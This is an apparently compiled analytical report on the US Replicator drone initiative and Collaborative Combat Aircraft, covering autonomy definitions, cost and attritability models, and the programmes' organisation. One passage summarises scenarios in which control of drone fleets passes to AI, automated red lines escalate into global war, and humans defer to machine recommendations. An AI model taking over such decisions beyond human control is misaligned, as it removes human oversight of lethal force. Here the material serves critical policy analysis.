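# The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative and Collaborative Combat Aircraft as Tests of Autonomy at Scale

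## What the two programmes are, and what it would mean for autonomy to move upward

Replicator and Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are two United States military efforts to field large numbers of uncrewed machines, with software doing part of the work that pilots and operators do now. Replicator began in August 2023 as a two-year push to field thousands of cheap drones. CCA is an Air Force programme to build jet aircraft without cockpits that fly beside crewed fighters. Both now have a record of promises, orders and deliveries. That record is relevant to a question that researchers of war and of artificial intelligence have argued about for about a decade, which is whether machines that fight single engagements will lead to machines that run campaigns or help decide between war and peace.

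### Replicator and CCA

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. The goal was to field autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" in several domains within 18 to 24 months, as she repeated a week later in remarks reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). She stressed that Replicator was not a new "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a standing programme with its own budget line. Senior officials would instead speed up existing projects. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), the team in charge worked under that unit, which is the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms.

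The Pentagon kept most of the systems it chose for Replicator secret. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, names those that officials have confirmed, among them the Switchblade 600, which destroys itself when it strikes a target, and the small drones Altius-600, Ghost-X and C-100. Press reports also name an uncrewed submarine, the Dive-LD. Seven companies supplied software for autonomy and for command and control. In September 2024, the then Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, set out a second phase, which focused on defence against small drones.

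Hicks justified Replicator as a way to help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The United States would spread its combat power over many inexpensive machines rather than match China ship for ship. No single loss would matter much, and an enemy would have more to find and hit. Ideally, the enemy would also use interceptor missiles that cost far more than the drones they shot down. Officials drew this lesson from Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against Russia's larger army.

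CCA is an Air Force programme and involves much bigger machines. Anduril and General Atomics are building the first batch, the YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A respectively. The Air Force says the aircraft could carry out air combat, ground attack, jamming and reconnaissance under the direction of human pilots. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) puts the expected price at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's. It also records a notional fleet of 1,000, which an Air Force official calculated in 2023 by pairing two CCA with each of about 500 advanced fighters. The Air Force has since awarded the first production contracts (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*) and now plans a fleet of at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

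China prompted CCA too, though less because of the number of aircraft it has. The Congressional Research Service ties the programme to China's long-range missiles and air defences, which have made it harder for American fighters to control the air. The Air Force has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much, and cheaper uncrewed aircraft might let it send enough at once to overwhelm those defences.

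Since 5 September 2025 the Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War, a secondary title under Executive Order 14347.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Pentagon officials described the Replicator machines as "attritable". An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders accept losing some in use, though its makers design it for repeated use. An expendable system works once, like a missile. A loitering munition, which waits over an area before striking a target, is expendable because the strike destroys it. Replicator bought one such weapon, the Switchblade 600, so some of the machines that officials called attritable were expendable. Both terms describe price and use but do not specify the software, so a drone that a person steers by hand from take-off to landing can still be attritable.

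The U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines them as systems that, once a person has switched them on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself into the target, as long as a person selected the target or group. The group must be a specific one, such as a given formation of enemy tanks. If the operator instead assigns the weapon a class of targets, such as any tank of a particular model, the weapon selects the targets itself. If a person watches an autonomous weapon and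 can stop it, the directive calls it operator-supervised. It still counts as autonomous because it needs no permission to fire.

The same drone can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses the Altius as an example. Anduril has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision once the drone has identified a possible target, which makes it semi-autonomous in use. The classification depends on design choices and operating procedure, and a military could change its procedure without buying a new airframe. Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radar transmitters, arguably already met the Pentagon's technical definition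 of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The 2023 wording applied throughout Replicator's original two years.

### Three levels of war

Military writers sort decisions in war into three levels by scope. The tactical level covers single engagements. The operational level covers campaigns, which link many engagements to one purpose. The strategic level covers national aims and the decision to fight or escalate.

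Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small quadcopter drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, involved decisions at all three levels. An operator who chose a target on a screen made a tactical decision. The planners who chose to hit several distant airfields in one operation, to wear down Russia's bomber force, made an operational one. The government's decision to strike that far inside a nuclear-armed state was strategic.

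Just Security describes quadcopters with some autonomy: they could adjust their flight after losing the radio link, and could identify and rank targets by computer vision, while people made the final selection. All of that software worked at the tactical level. The attack had strategic consequences because Russia lost bombers, but no machine took part in deciding on the campaign or on the risk of Russian retaliation. Wars have always included tactical acts with strategic consequences, which are different from strategic decisions made by a machine.

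### Number, function and level

"More autonomy" can therefore mean three different things, and the two programmes need a separate score on each.

Number is how many machines there are, which depends on whether we count those on contract, delivered or fielded. A machine on contract has been ordered and funded but may be years from delivery, and a delivered one may sit in a warehouse. A fielded machine is in the hands of a unit with the training and supplies to use it.

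Function is what the machine does without a person. Flight autonomy keeps an aircraft flying safely along a route. Mission autonomy chooses manoeuvres, sensor use and tactics to carry out a task set by a person. Collaborative autonomy lets several machines divide a task among themselves, and swarming is the same thing on a large scale. Selecting targets is another function, and it determines whether a weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

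Level is where the delegated decision sits: in the engagement, in the campaign, or in the choice to fight or escalate.

Suppose an army flies ten thousand drones a month, each steered by a pilot. It scores very high on number but almost nothing on function, because the software does little more than hold the aircraft steady and people still make every decision that matters, at every level. Now suppose a headquarters runs a single program that takes in the aim of a campaign, works out which airfields, depots and bridges to attack over the next two weeks and in what order, and sends out the orders with no officer altering them. This is only one system, and it doesn't fly or fire anything, but it has taken over an operational decision, which none of the drones came close to doing. An army could buy piloted drones for years without getting any closer to such a program, and it could install the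 program while every aircraft it owned still had a pilot.

Parts of that planner are already on offer. Scale AI, a technology company, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders at every level. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such software would fall under the Pentagon's directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes militaries bringing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into the strategic decision-making systems that govern the use of force, a parallel development often overlooked in the debate over lethal autonomy. So far these tools mostly advise, but they could bring autonomy into the upper levels without involving drones, and we could not detect that by counting drones.

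### The forecast and the sceptical reply

The forecast under test is that tactical autonomy, once common, will draw machines into operational and strategic decisions, and that this will raise the risk of escalation too fast for people to stop. "Upward creep" here means this movement of machines into higher-level decisions. It could happen through a formal order that hands a decision to a computer, or while a person still signs everything but no longer uses their own judgement.

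The best worked-out mechanism is speed. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, starts from the fact that militaries want AI partly to act faster than an opponent can respond. If both sides succeed, a conventional war moves faster, and a government may fear losing before its leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To protect itself, it can adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands) or pre-delegation (authorizing others in advance to launch). Humans can still make the launch decision under either policy, but there is less time for anyone to catch a machine's error, as the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he reported an apparent American missile attack as a malfunction.

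An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that humans will become bottlenecks in machine-speed decision systems and will improvise by approving decisions in bundles, deferring too much to AI recommendations, or changing settings without permission. The machine would then have control in practice, though a person would remain in charge on paper. James Johnson, a political scientist, expects in an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the line between prediction, which is meant for machines, and judgement, which is meant for humans, will blur. Nobody could then reliably contain the strategic effects of tactical decisions made with AI support. This worries him because, as he argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), AI cannot reliably replace people in the judgements that inform strategy.

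*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of scenarios in which nearly everyone dies, contains the starkest version of the forecast. Human operators first control fleets of drones remotely. As the fleets grow into the tens of millions and the software gets better at handling them, almost all control passes to AI. Governments then write their red lines into code. One border violation triggers an automated response, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange escalates into global war. In this scenario, the growing number of drones expands the functions that AI performs, which in turn raises the level of autonomy.

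Rivalry between states could push the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a race in AI would shorten decision time in a crisis until some state delegated nuclear launch, most plausibly a weaker state that was losing ground. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system, also known as Perimeter, as a precedent, though the precedent fits only in part. Horowitz notes disagreement over how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if the General Staff did not respond after a nuclear attack, the system would have passed launch authority to local human commanders. Perimeter also did not grow out of a large force of autonomous tactical weapons.

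The danger of runaway escalation does not strictly depend on autonomy moving upward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares autonomous weapons that meet in combat with the trading algorithms behind the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Each system reacts to the other, and violence could spread before anyone intervenes, even though every decision involved might be tactical. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, had already warned that autonomous weapons would spread, feed an arms race and make crises less stable. The forecast combines the claim that higher-level decisions will be delegated with the claim that escalation will outrun human control, and one could be true without the other.

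Horowitz himself doubts that autonomy will inevitably move upward. Leaders generally want to control escalation themselves, and he expects states to be less willing to take dangerous risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

A blunter sceptical reply is that even tactical autonomy is arriving late and in small numbers. Replicator was supposed to field thousands of systems by August 2025, but the Congressional Research Service reports that a former defence official put the total at only hundreds. The sceptic argues that so few systems create little pressure yet for humans to hand over campaign planning or nuclear decisions.

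## Attritable aircraft: price, acceptable loss and what cheapness leaves out

Whether an aircraft is attritable depends partly on the mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Air Force's test is whether a commander can tolerate putting the aircraft at risk. A commander might risk a drone against a missile site on the first night of a war, but not risk the same drone to photograph a supply road.

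### When a loss is acceptable

We can write the commander's choice as a rule. Send the aircraft if

*V > p × C*

where *V* is the value of the mission, *p* is the probability of losing the aircraft on it, and *C* is the aircraft's price. To compare the two sides we need *V* in dollars, so it stands for the most that the commander's side would pay for the result, which nobody can measure precisely. For an expendable weapon *p* equals 1, and the rule reduces to whether the target is worth more than the weapon.

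The upper end of the Air Force's target price for a CCA is $30 million. An F-35 fighter has recently cost an average of $101 million with its engine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They're Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*. If a mission is worth $5 million and either aircraft has a 10% chance of being lost (both numbers are invented), the expected loss is $3 million for the CCA and $10.1 million for the F-35, so the commander sends the CCA and keeps the fighter at home. For this mission, the CCA is worth sending until the chance of loss reaches about 17%, and the F-35 only until it reaches 5%.

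That calculation omits the risk to the pilot. We could add a dollar figure for a life to *C*, but it is clearer to treat the pilot's risk as a separate limit. Suppose the mission is worth $20 million, so that both aircraft pass the money test. Assume also that half of all shoot-downs end in the pilot's death or capture, which puts the pilot's risk at 1 in 20. A commander who will accept no more than 1 in 200 must hold the fighter back, whatever the mission is worth, but can send the CCA. The commander could also send an uncrewed aircraft that cost as much as an F-35, so having no pilot aboard can matter more than a low price. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, made a similar point in 2024. Even if CCA were not cheap, he said, they would let the service "take risks we wouldn't take with something that has a person in it", as quoted in Air & Space Forces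 Magazine's *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound*.

A lower price does not always lower the expected loss, because *p* depends partly on *C*. Stealth and better defences raise the price but make an aircraft more likely to return. If a $20 million aircraft had a 15% chance of loss per flight and a $30 million one had an 8% chance (assumed figures again), the expected loss per flight would be $3 million for the cheaper aircraft and $2.4 million for the more expensive one. Robert Winkler of Kratos, a drone maker, told the same 2024 panel that designers look for the point where an aircraft will probably return but does not cost so much that commanders are afraid to use it.

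The rule also covers only one mission at a time, while a war consists of many. Benitez (2026), in *From Slogan to Standard*, argues that a force has "affordable mass" only if it can replace its losses as fast as it takes them. He runs a drone start-up and discloses his commercial interest, but the arithmetic supports him. If 150 CCA each fly one mission with a 10% chance of loss, about 15 will not return. *Air Combat Command Planner*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the president of General Atomics' aircraft business as saying in 2023 that 200 aircraft a year would be "considerable production". That is about 17 a month, enough to replace the losses if each of the 150 aircraft flew roughly one mission a month. At a 1% chance of loss, each could fly about eleven.

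Even an expensive aircraft can pass this test if factories build enough of them. Benitez notes that the US Army Air Forces lost 100 to 250 heavy bombers a month in 1944 and kept fighting, partly because a single plant was building about 650 B-24s a month. Those bombers carried crews, so being able to replace the aircraft did not make the losses acceptable in any other sense.

In a more recent case, the United States lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers, which are remotely piloted drones, in the 2026 war with Iran. The air force chief of staff still called the Reaper perhaps the campaign's most valuable player, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026). A current Reaper with a full set of sensors can cost up to $50 million, so the losses came to as much as $1.2 billion. Commanders evidently found the missions worth the risk. But General Atomics had closed the production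 line in 2025 and had fewer than ten aircraft left to sell. The fleet fell to about 135, 54 below the Air Force's own minimum. Benitez counts the Reaper as a drone whose losses have become acceptable, partly because the Air Force planned to retire it anyway, but the fleet did not meet his own standard of replacement.

The enemy can also recover sensors, software and mission data from a wreck, and Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending "Attritability" of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026) argues that these can be worth far more than the airframe. We can account for this by replacing *C* with *C + kD*, where *k* is the chance that the enemy recovers something useful from a lost aircraft and *D* is the damage that follows. *D* may be close to zero for a simple quadcopter, but it could exceed the purchase price for a jet with secret software.

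### The cost-exchange ratio

The case for cheap drones also rests on what the enemy must spend to stop them. The cost-exchange ratio is

*(interceptor price × shots per kill) ÷ drone price*

A ratio above 1 means that the defender spends more on shooting down the drone than the attacker spent on buying it.

LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone that US forces have used against Iranian targets, costs about $35,000. Benitez puts the price of a Patriot air-defence missile at $3 million. If the defender needs two missiles per kill, which is an assumption, it spends $6 million to destroy the drone, about 171 times the drone's price. Against a $30 million CCA, the same two missiles cost the defender 20 cents for every dollar it destroys. At two missiles per kill, the exchange favours the attacker only if the aircraft costs less than $6 million. The two sides would break even on a $30 million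 CCA if the defender needed ten missiles to shoot it down. This example uses the Patriot's price in place of Chinese interceptor prices, which may differ a good deal.

The ratio for a cheap drone can also fall sharply. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* notes Ukraine's success with cheap drones that hunt other drones. If a defender used two such interceptors at an assumed $5,000 each, the ratio for LUCAS would drop from 171 to about 0.3. Poor reliability lowers the ratio too. Benitez points out that a $200,000 weapon with half the reliability is in effect a $400,000 weapon, since the attacker needs two to do the work of one.

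A high ratio can make sense for the defender, who may be spending $6 million to save a $100 million aircraft on the ground. More often, the defender's problem is running out of missiles. Defense Daily reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States lost half to two-thirds of its missile interceptors between June 2025 and the summer of 2026. Drones can exhaust a stock like that even when the defender can easily afford each shot.

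CCA supporters can reply that a jet carrying missiles should be judged by what it shoots down. Major General Scott Jobe, then a senior planner at the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said the service's analysis showed CCA changing "loss-exchange ratios dramatically in our favor", as quoted in The War Zone's *'Affordable Mass' Concept Driving Air Force's New Advanced Drone Initiative*. A loss-exchange ratio compares the aircraft each side loses and leaves out the cost of the defender's missiles, so a CCA could do well on it and still do badly on the cost-exchange ratio.

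### What the machines cost

Published prices often mix the cost of the machine alone with the cost of the whole package. For 2026 the Army asked for 294 Switchblade 600 rounds at $170,000 each, a price that covers the munition, with its camera and warhead, but not the control stations. DefenseScoop's *Army's fiscal 2026 budget proposal aims to equip infantry brigades* puts the whole request at about $68 million, or $231,000 per round. The difference covers control units and other items. HigherGov's *Launched Effects Family*, a summary of the budget line, lists programme management, support equipment and the cost of getting the weapon to units.

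The most specific public figures for the Altius-600 come from sales to Taiwan, reported in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024) and Army Recognition's *Taiwan discloses procurement quantities of ALTIUS 700M and 600ISR drones*. The CCA figure comes from officials' statements in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

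| System | Price per aircraft or round | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | $170,000 | Munition with camera and warhead | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Switchblade 600, full request | About $231,000 | Adds control units and other programme costs | DefenseScoop |
| Altius-600M, 2024 sale | About $1.03 million | Munition with camera and warhead, launchers, trailers, ground control and training drones | Defense Security Cooperation Agency |
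| Altius-700M and 600ISR, 2025 sale | Under $550,000 on average | Attack and reconnaissance drones together | Army Recognition |
| Army drone class that includes Ghost-X and C-100 | About $530,000 | Half of a two-drone system, with controls and cameras | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| CCA, first batch | Under roughly $30 million | Aircraft; separate contracts for mission software | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

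The per-unit prices for both Altius sales, the full Switchblade request and the Army drone class are totals divided by quantities, so none of them is the price of the machine alone. In 2020 the Air Force suggested a price range of $2 million to $20 million for the class that includes the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a Kratos jet that grew out of Air Force research on low-cost attritable aircraft. That range is too wide to be much help in estimating the Valkyrie's own price.

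In 2022 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall spoke of a CCA costing half as much as a crewed aircraft or less. By 2024 the target was a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, according to The War Zone's *CCA Loyal Wingmen Drones To Cost Quarter To Third Of An F-35*, and it later settled at about a third. That target rises with the F-35's price. In 2023 Breaking Defense's *CCA fighter wingmen drones won't be 'attritable,' despite 'common misconception'* put the F-35 at $80 million, a third of which is about $27 million. A third of the 2026 price of $101 million is about $34 million, so the increase in the F-35's price alone raised the CCA target by about $7 million.

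In March 2026 the officer in charge said that the programme was running below its original target of $30 million per aircraft, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this because the actual price is secret, and they cannot tell whether the public figure includes the missiles a CCA would carry. Analysts who divide the first purchase budget by the number of aircraft get only a rough estimate of the price, because that budget also pays for initial spare parts, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* points out.

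Support costs could widen or narrow the cost gap with crewed fighters. The Congressional Research Service reports that Air Force officials expect operators to train mostly in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance. But Benitez said in 2023, when he worked for the software company Shield AI, that most uncrewed aircraft then in use needed four to five times as many people as crewed ones. If the same were true of CCA, staff costs would cancel out much of the saving on the airframe.

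### Why the size of the order matters

Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. The standard learning-curve formula is

*cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^b, where b = log r ÷ log 2*

Here *r* is the fraction of the cost that remains each time total output doubles. On an 85% curve, *r* is 0.85 and *b* is about −0.23, so each doubling cuts the cost of the latest unit by 15%.

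In DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026), defence budget analyst Travis Sharp estimated a first order of about 30 aircraft and, by the same reasoning, expected early ones to cost more than later ones. If, for illustration, the 30th CCA costs $30 million and the learning curve is 85%, the 60th would cost $25.5 million, the 240th $18.4 million and the 960th $13.3 million. To bring the price down to $10 million, the manufacturer would have to build about 3,250 aircraft, more than three times the Air Force's notional fleet of 1,000. That number depends heavily on the curve. At 80%, about 900 aircraft would be enough, while at 90% it would take more than 40,000.

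The curve applies only if the factory keeps making much the same aircraft. Splitting an order evenly between two manufacturers gives each of them one fewer doubling of output. If Anduril and General Atomics each built 480 CCA on the curve above, the last aircraft from each would cost $15.7 million, compared with $13.3 million if one company built all 960. Competition might lower prices enough to make up the difference, but the formula does not account for it.

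Both programmes plan frequent redesign, which also works against the curve. Officials want to use Replicator systems for a much shorter time than traditional weapons and then replace them with new designs. General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, wanted short-lived CCA so that industry would earn money from "design rather than sustainment", as he put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin Says CCA Will Be 'Pathfinder' for New Way of Acquisition*. Inside Unmanned Systems warns that constant competition and short product lives may prevent the economies of scale that make drones cheap. Benitez recommends sharing components between models, so that volume builds up in motors, radios and circuit boards even when the airframe changes.

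China has had this advantage in small drones. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history of Replicator, write that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the commercial market and the supply of many components, while American makers of attritable systems had not matured. A large Pentagon order was partly a way to give the American makers the volume they lacked.

### What a low price removes

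Much of what a cheap aircraft lacks is sensors. Winkler said that "CCA-type equipment" cost about $1,200 a pound, against $4,000 to $6,000 for crewed fighters and reconnaissance aircraft, but that the mission equipment would be the major cost. The Air Force had excellent but expensive sensors and nothing suitable in the middle of the price range. According to Kunkel, the Air Force made the first CCA a "missile truck", meant mainly to carry extra air-to-air missiles, because that role would have the most effect on the battlefield. The role also suits a cheap aircraft because another aircraft can find the target, but it makes the CCA more dependent on its radio link.

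Range is another limit. The Switchblade 600 can stay connected to its operator for about 25 miles, depending on terrain, according to The War Zone's *Switchblade 600 Kamikaze Drone Is The First Named Replicator Program Weapon*. That distance is useful to an infantry brigade, but in the western Pacific someone would first have to carry the launcher close to the enemy. The Congressional Research Service lists range among the open questions about whether Replicator's systems suit the region they were meant for.

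Computing and protected radios also cost money. AeroVironment advertises onboard target recognition, encrypted GPS, networked radios and 20% more endurance for the Block 2 version of its Switchblade 600. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that American-supplied military drones became notorious in Ukraine for their vulnerability to jamming.

These omissions both encourage autonomy and limit it. A drone with a weak radio link loses its operator when the enemy jams it, which gives the buyer a reason to let software finish the attack. But software needs good sensor data and enough computing power to tell a tank from a tractor, and a very cheap drone may have neither. Such drones will therefore probably be able to hold a course or follow a target that the operator has already marked well before they can search an area and choose a target themselves. Over time buyers may rely more on software, because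 copying a program onto another thousand drones costs almost nothing, while every drone needs its own radio. The Block 2 Switchblade has both better radios and better target recognition, so its maker has not had to choose between them.

The risk of capture, however, gives a buyer who expects to lose hundreds of machines over enemy territory a reason to keep the best sensors and the most advanced software off them. The Army wants its cheapest attack drones to leave no sensitive components for the enemy to recover.

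### The argument over the word

Air Force officials and advisers have disagreed about whether CCA are attritable. The service's Scientific Advisory Board had supported the idea of cheap, disposable wingmen, Breaking Defense reports, but in March 2023 Jobe called the idea a "common misconception". He said the service would reuse the aircraft for perhaps 5, 10 or 15 years, though a field commander could still decide to send one on a one-way mission. Jobe had earlier warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leaders* against saving too much. If a pilot counts on a group of CCA and they don't show up because they are unreliable, he said, "we got the cost too low".

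In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have capped the price of an expendable CCA at $3 million, an attritable one at $10 million and an "exquisite" one, whose loss would not be acceptable, at $25 million. Kendall said he did not know where the categories came from. Representative Rob Wittman, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, replied that they had originally been the Air Force's idea, according to Defense One's *Air Force bristles at congressional cost limits for robot wingmen* (2023). The caps did not become law. A $30 million CCA would have exceeded even the highest cap, as well as the $20 million top of the Air Force's 2020 range.

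The Navy was stricter about price. In 2024 it wanted "consumable" wingmen at about $15 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy aiming for $15M price tag for CCA drones* (2024). Breaking Defense's *Navy says future drone wingmen need to come in under $15 million* (2024) quotes Rear Admiral Stephen Tedford, who ran the Navy's uncrewed aircraft programmes. He wanted each aircraft to fly for "a couple hundred hours" and to be used as a target or a weapon in its last hour. By the definitions used here, the Navy's aircraft would be attritable for most of its life and expendable on its last flight.

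The Air Force has since partly returned to seeking cheaper aircraft. Kendall had said he could accept a second batch of CCA that cost 20 or 30 percent more than the first. The War Zone's *Air Force's Next Batch Of Collaborative Combat Drones Could Be Less 'Exquisite'* later reported that Kunkel expected at least some of that batch to be cheaper, to "provide mass". By 2026 the service was studying both cheaper and more expensive designs. The House Armed Services Committee complained in 2024 that the Pentagon's definition of attritable "remains ambiguous" and asked for dollar amounts. Small Wars Journal found in July 2026 that no statute, regulation or formal policy yet defined the word.

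How attritable CCA are depends on the test. They fit the decision rule for valuable missions, because no pilot is aboard and the expected loss is about a third of an F-35's at the same level of danger. But they fail the House's price test, and against a $3 million missile they fail the cost-exchange test by a wide margin. Replicator's small drones pass more easily on price, which is one reason not to apply conclusions about one programme to the other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 'Very Opposed' to Lawmakers' Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs* quotes Kendall calling Replicator "a completely separate thing" from CCA.

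### Losing a machine and hitting the wrong target

None of these tests measures the risk of killing the wrong people. The expected number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate, whatever the machine costs. A $170,000 munition would do the same harm to the passengers on a bus as a $30 million jet that hit it with the same warhead. A commander may reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing a drone but refuse a 1% chance of hitting the bus.

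Price can still affect error indirectly. Low prices allow more strikes, and at an assumed error rate of 2%, ten strikes produce on average 0.2 wrongful ones, while a thousand produce 20. Cheap sensors may also raise the error rate. But if the owner is willing to lose a machine, it may go closer and watch for longer before anyone decides to fire. The Army stresses in its documents on the Switchblade programme that a soldier can abort an attack in flight, for example if the enemy is using human shields. The budget summary describes the family of weapons as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop.

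Officials' formal definitions mostly separate the risk of losing an aircraft from the risk of letting software select targets. The Air Force's wording concerns loss, while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers target selection. Replicator's label, "attritable autonomous", blurred the distinction somewhat by pairing a term about price with one about software. Some critics instead emphasize autonomy. Klare, in *U.S. to Supply Taiwan With Attack Drones*, describes the small drones in a 2024 sale as using AI to locate and attack targets "with minimal human oversight". This claim about how the drones function is hard to reconcile with the Army's account of how soldiers control the Switchblade.

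Small Wars Journal comes closer to merging the two risks. It proposes scoring each system on criteria that include the supply of materials, the risk of capture and sensitivity to the rules of engagement, then combining the scores so that "no single factor dominates". The criteria are useful, but a combined score is the wrong way to handle error. A drone that factories can replace quickly could make up for a poor score on the rules of engagement with a good supply score, although fast production does nothing for the people the drone hits by mistake. A separate limit on error, like the limit on the pilot's risk in the example above, would prevent this.

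The same article argues that leaders may use force more readily if they expect to lose only machines. This is plausible, but the article supports it with reasoning and cites no case in which cheap drones led a government to go to war. The Reaper losses over Iran show that commanders will accept heavy losses of uncrewed aircraft once a campaign is under way. If cheap machines did make governments more willing to fight, they would change a strategic decision that people would still make.

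## How Replicator was organised and paid for

Replicator began as an attempt to change how the Pentagon buys equipment, and the people behind it chose drones only later. Hicks and Sherman give the fullest account of how it went from idea to order, but both had a stake in it, since Hicks ran the initiative and Sherman helped write the speech that launched it. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (2025) provides a check on their account, drawing on 29 interviews with people in government, industry and universities, although one of the three writers had worked at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which coordinated the purchases.

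### One capability and one deadline

From 2021 a group that Hicks had set up identified more than 40 barriers to innovation in the Pentagon and made senior officials responsible for removing the most important ones. A separate effort to clear obstacles for selected weapons programmes showed results sooner, speeding them up by two to four years on average. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, concluded that the department should make one "big bet" on a single type of equipment, which might persuade people who had stopped believing in reform if it arrived soon enough. For a few weeks the type of equipment was undecided, and she and Hicks called the plan "The Thing".

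Hicks chose uncrewed systems partly because she had watched the services neglect them for years, including a Navy carrier drone that ended up as a tanker. US Indo-Pacific Command had also put them at the top of its list of things for DIU to speed up. She wanted visible progress before October 2024, when the Biden administration's last five-year budget plan would begin, because Congress would not put large sums into autonomy without evidence that industry could deliver.

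The charter for the initiative is dated 28 August 2023, the day of the launch. The services, the Joint Staff and the regional commands had all agreed to its wording, under which a steering group would work on one operational problem at a time, for 18 months each. But the charter did not include the name Replicator or mention that the first problem would be cheap autonomous machines. Senior leaders had therefore agreed to a fast procedure before most of them could comment on what it would be used to buy.

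Hicks then announced Replicator before anyone had picked a system. She had seen colleagues weaken or delay other leaders' ideas, and a public promise would be hard to take back. The service secretaries' staffs received the final speech only the evening before. The late notice protected the initiative, but Haley and colleagues found that it also made the services slow to plan the training, staffing and maintenance needed to field the systems after delivery.

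### Who chose and who bought

Hicks chaired the steering group with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group met every three months and included the service secretaries and regional commanders. A working group under DIU's director, Doug Beck, met about once a month to deal with problems between those meetings. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the same arrangement.

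Hicks called DIU the "engine room", but the services ran their own programmes and did most of the buying, as Senate appropriators preferred. Hicks also had in mind the central task force that Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, had used to get surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan. The task force worked quickly but did little to change how the services bought things afterwards.

The steering group first met a month after the launch. Some service leaders wanted more market research, and one service wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with its other plans. The group had until December to match machines to military needs. This normally takes one to two years because the offices work in sequence: a regional command states a need, the Joint Staff checks it, and then a service checks it. For Replicator, officials from all three settled the matter together on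 a secure call. Meanwhile, other teams estimated how many machines the factories could build and what each would cost, and checked which existing contracts the Pentagon could use.

Replicator saved some time because Hicks announced it without a formal requirement, the document that normally starts a purchase. DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find requirements it had already approved that fitted the machines, according to Haley and colleagues. They report that this is common in rapid purchases and see little risk in it for products that companies already sell, but they would keep the full process for aircraft carriers and fighter jets.

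The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) also had a faster way of finding suppliers. It publishes a short description of a problem, gives companies about ten days to reply in five pages or fifteen slides, and invites the best to pitch. It then negotiates a contract under a legal authority that exempts the contract from most procurement rules. This last stage was meant to take two or three months but averaged more than six in fiscal year 2023. In November 2023, DIU said it would open such a competition for uncrewed systems in December.

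### Where the money came from

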